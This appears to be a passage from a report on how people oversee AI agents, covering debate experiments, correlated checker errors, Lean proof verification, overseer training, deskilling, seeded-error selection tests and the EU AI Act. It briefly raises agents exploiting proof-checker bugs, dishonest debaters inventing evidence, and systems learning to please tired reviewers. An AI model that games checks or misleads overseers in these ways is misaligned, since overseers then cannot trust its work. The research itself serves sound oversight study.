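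A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. The exam questions had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the participants did alone. The model, asked directly, was also right 57% of the time. If people copied it whenever they didn't know the answer, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what the participants achieved. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard, so careful questioning may still have added something. The same calculation for the reading questions gives 72%, below the actual 77%. There, participants could search the story for the words the model quoted. Much of the success on the exams may therefore have come from what people already knew, which is domain expertise in a small dose.

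The experiment was also small, with only four people's results counted for each task, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who did far better alone than the others did. Unlike most overseers, participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which habits worked.

### Judging a debate about a hidden story

In debate, a more elaborate procedure, two equally capable debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who can't answer the question alone decides who is right. Debate rests on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

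In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters, many from a university debating team, could read the stories and show the judge short quotations marked as genuine. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, yet judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the two methods did about equally well (78% and 80%). GPT-4 chose poor quotations and argued badly for wrong answers, so a lone adviser misled judges less often.

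Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI debaters' arguments by generating several drafts of each and having a model select the most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In tests with AI judges, decisions became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did.

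| Experiment | Non-experts alone | With one adviser | With a debate | With the full text or expert knowledge | Gap closed by the best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 75% | – | 90% | 55% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 49% | 77% | – | 94% | 63% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 93% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 97% |

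The adviser in the first two rows was a model trying to help, so those figures aren't comparable with consultancy. The figures for experts and readers of the full text are estimates from other data. The 89% in the last row is probably too low, because Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that earlier readers had all answered correctly. Debate therefore probably closed somewhat less than 97% of the gap.

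The judges knew nothing about the stories, so any lasting differences between them came from general reasoning or process skill. In Michael and colleagues' study, the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, though luck would produce some differences between judges in such small samples. Judges stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, before either side could answer the other, and they missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%. Training could probably reduce both kinds of mistake. Asking questions seems to matter less, since Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a transcript.

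### Why a hidden story is a poor stand-in for expertise

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks facts, and one genuine quotation can settle whether a character left the house before midnight. On a medical question, a judge without medical training also lacks the ability to interpret the facts in front of them. Suppose two debaters disagree about a grey patch on an X-ray, which the judge can see as well as they can. If one debater says that the patch's edge is too smooth for a tumour, the judge can't tell whether the edge is smooth or whether smoothness matters.

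Some expertise can be conveyed in a quotation. In the heart-attack example from the red-teaming workshop, a debater could have quoted a textbook on how late the typical sign can appear, and a non-expert could have followed the argument. Hidden stories are a reasonable model of the expertise that people can look up.

The judge in a debate needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. This suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence, not from judging it better.

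An agent's activity log is quite like the hidden story in the debate experiments, in that the log is too long for the overseer to read, but software can confirm that a quotation from it is genuine. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but they never finished, a second model could quote the lines that show this. The debate results are therefore more encouraging for checking what an agent did than for checking whether its work was sound.

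### Tests on questions that need real knowledge

Recchia and colleagues tested simpler procedures on questions that required specialist knowledge. In their first study, 192 people used a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage, perhaps because it also made people doubt some correct answers.

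In the second study, participants searched online to check GPT-4's long answers, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research them. The guidance gave that group no overall advantage. After searching, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A non-expert who cross-checks an answer by searching may look mainly for support or fail to see that a source contradicts it.

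Debate did better in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The judges were 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, and the debaters were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy. Much of the difference came from cases where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, in which judges who had started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time.

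In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

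This is a real improvement, but it started from a low level. Each question had two options, and with roughly 90 judges in the debate condition, the interval around 58% runs from about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. More confident judges were more accurate, though. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among judges who were at least 75% confident.

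Carro and colleagues also put the questions to five commercial models, which answered between 84% and 93% of them correctly before seeing any debate. A person who copied any of these models would have done much better than the average human judge. But copying is safe only if the model is honest and usually right, and debate is meant to help overseers who can't assume that.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps an AI judge assess answers to programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, another could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less after seeing a critique and tended just to summarise the disagreement. A single critique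 gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. If people respond the same way, an overseer could ask for one independent critique instead of a debate, but would still have to check the critic's claims.

These procedures remain experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. Most of the experiments offered a choice between a few answers, one of which was right. An agent's overseer, however, has to judge a long piece of work that may contain several errors or none, without being given a correct alternative.

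### When two checkers make the same mistake

Debate, critique and second opinions all rely on one checker noticing what another has missed. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each checker misses and ρ the correlation between their misses:

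share that both miss = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both miss 12% of errors, three times as many as independent checkers would.

Comparing two models' answers can expose an error even when both are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions, independently, both are wrong on 4%, but they agree on a wrong answer on only about 1.3%. If the models instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on a wrong answer on 20% of questions, and comparing them reveals no errors.

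*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and when both were more accurate. A model from another company is therefore likely to be a better check than a second copy of the first model. But the most accurate models, which an overseer would naturally choose, also make the most similar mistakes. Part of this similarity may be due to the questions, since some wrong answers are close enough to the truth to mislead any good model.

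Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that discussion helps less when the judges are likely to share errors. The researchers instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In seven-member panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. The members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. Enlarging panels from three to seven members brought no reliable improvement.

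People may also do better when they judge separately. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes, giving more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss a debate they had already read did not improve accuracy.

Testing an answer in a different way is often a more independent check than asking for another opinion. Freestyle chess players could play out both engines' moves, and a programmer can run the code. A non-expert can use such checks without knowing the field well, provided they test what matters.

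### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest checking procedure. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so a person can learn whether a proof is valid without following the argument.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at inputs with a real part of ½, apart from the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

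A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof as valid.

Only the first of these requires knowledge of number theory. Dozens of people compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran many of the checks with an AI agent, Claude Code. One independent checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. In the first section's model, such checkers raise d, the chance of noticing an error, to nearly 1 for errors of logic.

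It also matters here that the checkers are independent of one another. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend running several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one won't be in the others. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The communities used it on Alpöge's proof, along with checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

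None of these programs can check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. For example, the statement "every zero of the zeta function with a real part greater than 1 has a real part of ½" is true because the function has no such zeros, and a checker would accept a short proof of it. But it isn't the Riemann hypothesis, and a person needs to know some mathematics to see why.

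People therefore still have to read the statement, which is much shorter than the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the 175,187 files contain everything that Alpöge claims to have proved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis itself more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Specialists in Lean and number theory had examined the version in Mathlib beforehand, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

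The release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. The statements of that hypothesis come from Alpöge's own files, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false, because some of the functions have zeros exactly on that boundary. A reader needs domain expertise to see why such a small difference matters.

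Few tasks that people give to agents have an agreed formal statement. In the earlier coffee company example, an agent could have given a valid proof that its program listed exactly the subscriptions that had changed that day, and most customers would still have lost their deliveries.

### Correct work that its authors don't understand

People can write a correct proof of the right theorem with AI and still be unable to explain it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

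The new rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the submission. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and how the proof overcomes the difficulties.

The rules treat correctness and understanding separately. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the paper to contain every proof and forbid authors to use the video to correct an error. But reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct proof can be rejected if nobody on the team can explain it.

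A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding, because authors may use AI to prepare it and some could rehearse an explanation they don't really follow. Answers to live questions, like those Ma and colleagues asked professionals about their own notebooks, would be harder to fake. STOC describes the rules as experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027.

The committee also worries about authors who can't explain why they studied a problem or what to investigate next. An agent's overseer faces similar questions when a task is finished, and can't use a proof checker to answer them.

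## Choosing, training and combining overseers

A proof checker can replace a good deal of expertise, but only where someone has stated exactly what counts as correct. For most of the work that agents do, an organisation has to find people who can judge the result, teach them what they lack, and divide the checking among them. Researchers have run several experiments on training but have tested selection and teamwork far less, so much of the advice on those two is inference.

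### What training changes

Twenty hours of training did not stop doctors from following bad advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The course had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial listing.

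Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (interval 8 to 20). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, scores on the other three were about 28 points lower with the altered recommendations.

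The trial shows that a course of this length, on top of a medical degree, leaves a large problem unsolved. The training may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how far untrained doctors' performance would have fallen.

Short warnings seem to make people more suspicious without making them better judges. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

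| | Short introduction | Text on limitations and use |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right recommendations | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| Difference | 25 points | 14 points |

Only the drop in accepting correct recommendations was statistically significant. The students who read the longer text became warier of all recommendations and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good ones from bad.

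Noticing an error can be of little help if the overseer can't correct it. In the puzzles, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Other attempts to encourage caution have had similar results. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which urging people to be sceptical of an AI's image classifications tended to worsen their performance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised test of three interventions on 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times. However, Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in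 which a short warning text did reduce the acceptance of wrong advice.

Practice has had more promising results, although the studies are less rigorous. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, then revised the prompt or asked a further question. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked important information.

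Pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time when they used one of the incomplete prompts, compared with 28% for other pupils. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Questioning the AI did not always help. Untrained pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about four points lower than when they kept it, while trained pupils who did the same scored no lower. The researchers suggest that untrained pupils did not know which information to keep.

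School timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science. The main analysis also left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. The results are good evidence that practice can briefly change how people question a chatbot, but weaker evidence that it improves their work.

*Looks Fine to Me* is the study closest to agent oversight. In its main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed its checks, and one that passed them despite a defect. Participants were told that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

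Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In both rounds, about 91% of attempts included some check beyond the compulsory ones, but in the second round the checks were better aimed and participants understood the results better. They recognised the defect in 54% of attempts, up from 31%.

In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have. Thinking of a result that would prove the code wrong is a process skill, but participants also had to know how refunds work. In five of the 71 attempts, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

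The improvement may not be due to feedback alone, because there was no comparison group without it. People also had more practice by the second round, and one participant said that the first results suggested "there might be a trap". Such suspicion may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in that second order.

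A course for overseers should therefore probably consist mostly of practice on realistic work, with sound outputs mixed in and quick feedback on both missed errors and false alarms. No randomised trial has compared such a course with a lecture or with no training. A better interface alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not noticeably improve their accuracy.

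### Losing the skills that oversight needs

An expert appointed as an overseer may lose some of the skill they were chosen for within a few years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an "irony of automation". As a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less ready when it fails.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who had begun to use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they carried out without it. The study covered four Polish centres, and every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according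 to The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may find fewer growths whatever tools they use. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods.

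A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
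| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. But the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds in the first. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%.

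The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they used AI when they would normally have been improving. Unchanged performance could therefore mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI performed better later, but the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

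The colonoscopy evidence therefore leaves open whether AI erodes skill, and the risk may be greater with agents. A doctor using AI that marks growths on the screen still has to steer the camera and look at the bowel, but someone who hands a whole program or report to an agent may do none of the underlying work for months. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one graduate student said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

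Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Overseers who mostly approve an agent's work get fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems. They then find the work harder to assess, and they delegate more of it. People who learn a field with an agent from the start may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing.

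Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired overseer approves work because it reads well, so a system trained on those approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of checking worse. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer no case in which researchers have observed the complete cycle.

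Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections. One is that people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs might solve the problem, but people seldom read them closely, and a wrong explanation can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues are also unwilling to wait for agents that need no oversight, because nobody has built one yet.

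*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes remedies that include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, and asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's. These precautions are sensible, and some draw on research into other kinds of automation, but the position paper did not test them on people who oversee agents. Nobody knows how much unaided practice a programmer or doctor would need. An organisation could at least measure the effect, as Pedersen and colleagues did, by comparing the quality of people's unaided work from one year to the next.

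### A selection test with seeded errors

The most direct way to find out whether someone can oversee an agent is to have them do it. In a work-sample test, candidates review real outputs from the agent they would supervise, some sound and some with seeded errors. They have the logs, tools and time they would have at work, and they say which outputs they would accept, reject or refer to someone else, and why.

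The test has to score two kinds of mistake, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose a share e of the agent's outputs is wrong. A candidate catches a share d of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects a share w of the sound ones. If a missed error costs M and a wrongly rejected output costs W, then

expected cost per output = e·(1 − d)·M + (1 − e)·w·W

Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong. Ines catches 80% of errors but wrongly rejects 20% of sound work, while Tom catches 60% and rejects 5%. In every hundred outputs, Ines misses two errors and rejects 18 sound outputs, while Tom misses four and rejects 4.5. Ines is the better choice only if missing an error is more than about seven times as bad as rejecting a sound output. That may well be true for drug doses but is unlikely for draft marketing emails.

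Experts can do worse than other people when an AI's suggestions are right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on a tutoring task. In three of the conditions with AI suggestions, the tutors were significantly more likely to answer wrongly when the AI was right. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI, so the tutors do not seem to have been worse at the task itself.

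Even a well-designed test measures a person's catch rate only roughly. With n seeded errors and a true catch rate of p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 seeded errors and a catch rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. A candidate who catches ten could have a true rate from about 28% to 72%. Two such candidates would need to differ by about 31 points, or six errors out of 20, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If one candidate's true rate is 50% and another's is 65%, the weaker one will catch at least as many errors as the stronger one about one time in five.

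The test would need 100 seeded errors to bring the standard error down to 5 points, and few employers could run a test that long. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent about six minutes on tasks where they missed the silent defect and 11 minutes on those where they fixed it. At those rates, even 20 flawed outputs and 20 sound ones would take between four and seven hours. A test of that size can screen out people who miss nearly everything, but it can't rank the candidates on a strong shortlist.

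All candidates should see the same errors, because some are much easier to find than others. The share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The errors should also resemble those the agent makes. For a programming agent, they might include a violation of a rule that only long-serving staff know, a crash on unusual input, and a report of tests that never finished.

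A candidate's test score is likely to overstate how many errors they will catch at work. Candidates know that a test contains errors, but at work they may see dozens of sound outputs in a row. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI seldom makes mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors, which they call canaries, in everyday work too. An overseer who missed them would take a break, change tasks or retrain. Over time, the results would also give a more precise measure than a single test. An overseer who reviews 200 outputs a week, four of them with planted errors, would see 20 planted errors in five weeks. Someone has to make sure that a missed canary never reaches a customer or patient.

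Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the practice has drawbacks. It is a form of surveillance, and managers may use the results to judge performance in ways staff never agreed to. If pay depends on the score, people may also learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. Nobody has yet shown that such a selection test predicts how well people oversee agents months later, so the case for it is inferred from how closely work samples match the job.

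### What titles, experience and confidence reveal

Job titles are a poor guide for choosing overseers because the relevant knowledge is often much narrower. An experienced programmer may not know the language the agent used or the delivery firm's rule about missing customers. In the data-science study, some of the people who counted as experts had no understanding of their own notebooks.

Years of experience have the same weakness, and did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Experience with agents was no better a predictor in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people who often gave agents multi-step tasks were no more thorough than those who seldom did, and fixed no more silent defects.

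Self-rated knowledge of Python was more useful than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The correlation was modest (0.34), and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which people supervised the same agent on work with known defects, and its results favour domain expertise.

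A tendency to think things through may matter as much as knowledge. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming tended to rely on AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), as did students with a greater "need for cognition", or enjoyment of mental effort (also 0.37). Neither correlation is strong enough to use for selecting individuals.

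An overseer's confidence is a very poor guide to their performance. When participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Seeing their results after the first round barely changed this. Familiarity with AI may make overconfidence worse, since Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more.

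Overseers' ratings of their own thoroughness can still be useful for comparing one person's reviews with each other. In one small study, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked each piece of work. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings were no more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones. But when participants rated a check as more thorough than usual for them, they had generally spent longer on it and were more likely to have fixed the defect. This suggests that a manager could reasonably ask an overseer which of the day's reviews they rushed, and have someone repeat those.

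### An expert, a referral or a pair

One arrangement is to teach a domain expert process skill and have them check everything. Another is to have a process specialist, who knows the agent well but not the field, check everything and refer doubtful cases to an expert. The third, and most expensive, is to have a specialist and an expert each review all the work. No study has compared the three with the same agent, so the choice has to rest on reasoning about which errors each would catch.

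Some errors are visible to any careful person, such as a missing section, a total that doesn't add up, or a claim that doesn't match the log. Others are silent unless the reviewer knows the field. In this invented example, the process specialist catches 80% of visible errors and 10% of silent ones, an expert without process training catches 50% and 80%, and an expert with that training catches 80% of both. The pair is the specialist and the untrained expert, who work separately and whose misses are independent.

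| Who reviews all the work | Errors caught per 100 if 90 are visible | Errors caught per 100 if 30 are visible |
|---|---|---|
| Process specialist | 73 | 31 |
| Expert without process training | 53 | 71 |
| Expert trained in process | 80 | 80 |
| Pair | 89 | 84 |

A process specialist who refers doubtful cases to a domain expert is a good choice when most errors are visible and a missed one is easy to correct. The expert then spends time only on the cases that need it. But the expert never sees an error that the specialist doesn't suspect. If 70 of every 100 errors are silent, the specialist catches only 31, however good the expert is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people tend to defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

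An expert can make referral safer in two ways. The expert can turn rules that outsiders wouldn't know into written tests, which expose some silent errors, and can also review a random sample of what the specialist approved. If a sample of 300 approved outputs contains no errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved outputs are wrong, provided the expert would have noticed the errors. If the sample is only 50, that upper limit rises to about 6%.

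An expert trained in process suits work in which silent errors are common and harmful enough to justify having an expert review every output. In the example, the training helps most when visible errors dominate, raising the expert's catch rate from 53 to 80. It adds only nine when silent errors dominate. These gains are assumptions, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues gives reason not to expect too much from a course.

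A pair is worth the extra time only when a missed error does serious harm. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a second review takes six minutes per output, or 100 hours in total. The pair would catch four or five more errors than the trained expert if most errors were visible, and about two more if most were silent. The second reviewer is then worthwhile if a missed error does as much harm as losing more than about 22 hours of work in the first case, or 45 in the second.

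Pairs also reject more sound work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, and either can block an output, together they will block nearly 10%. They should therefore discuss disagreements before sending work back, but record their own judgements first, since a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may stop looking for errors. A second reviewer adds less if the two have similar training and tend to miss the same errors.

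*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives some evidence that people and agents catch different errors. It tracked who introduced, noticed and fixed errors while a person and a team of agents ran three X-ray experiments. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense but rarely made the fix.

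That division of labour suggests using an agent as the process specialist and having a domain expert read the results. But the person caught only between 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of the agents introduced, and the study didn't test a different person or a second one. It supports giving reviewers different things to look for, but provides little evidence on how many reviewers to have.

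Overseers also need a reason to check work well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit when the work is approved, and that managers drop targets that reward output volume. Paying for accuracy probably isn't enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it was usually wrong. Payment raised the accuracy of people who could consult the model from 9% to 16%, but people without AI reached 27%.

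### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these choices for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

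Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act doesn't specify a number of training hours, a qualification or a test, but a deployer could use a work-sample test as evidence of competence. Most of the abilities in Article 14 are forms of process skill, but an overseer can hardly interpret a credit assessment correctly without knowing something about lending.

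The Act requires a pair of overseers in one situation, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety checks under other EU laws. Many agents, including most that write ordinary software, fall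 outside the high-risk rules.

Mitchell and colleagues note that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people realistically can. A company could give an employee the training and authority to stop an agent, then assign them more work than anyone could read. The company would still have to measure how many errors that employee catches in a normal week to know whether the oversight works.
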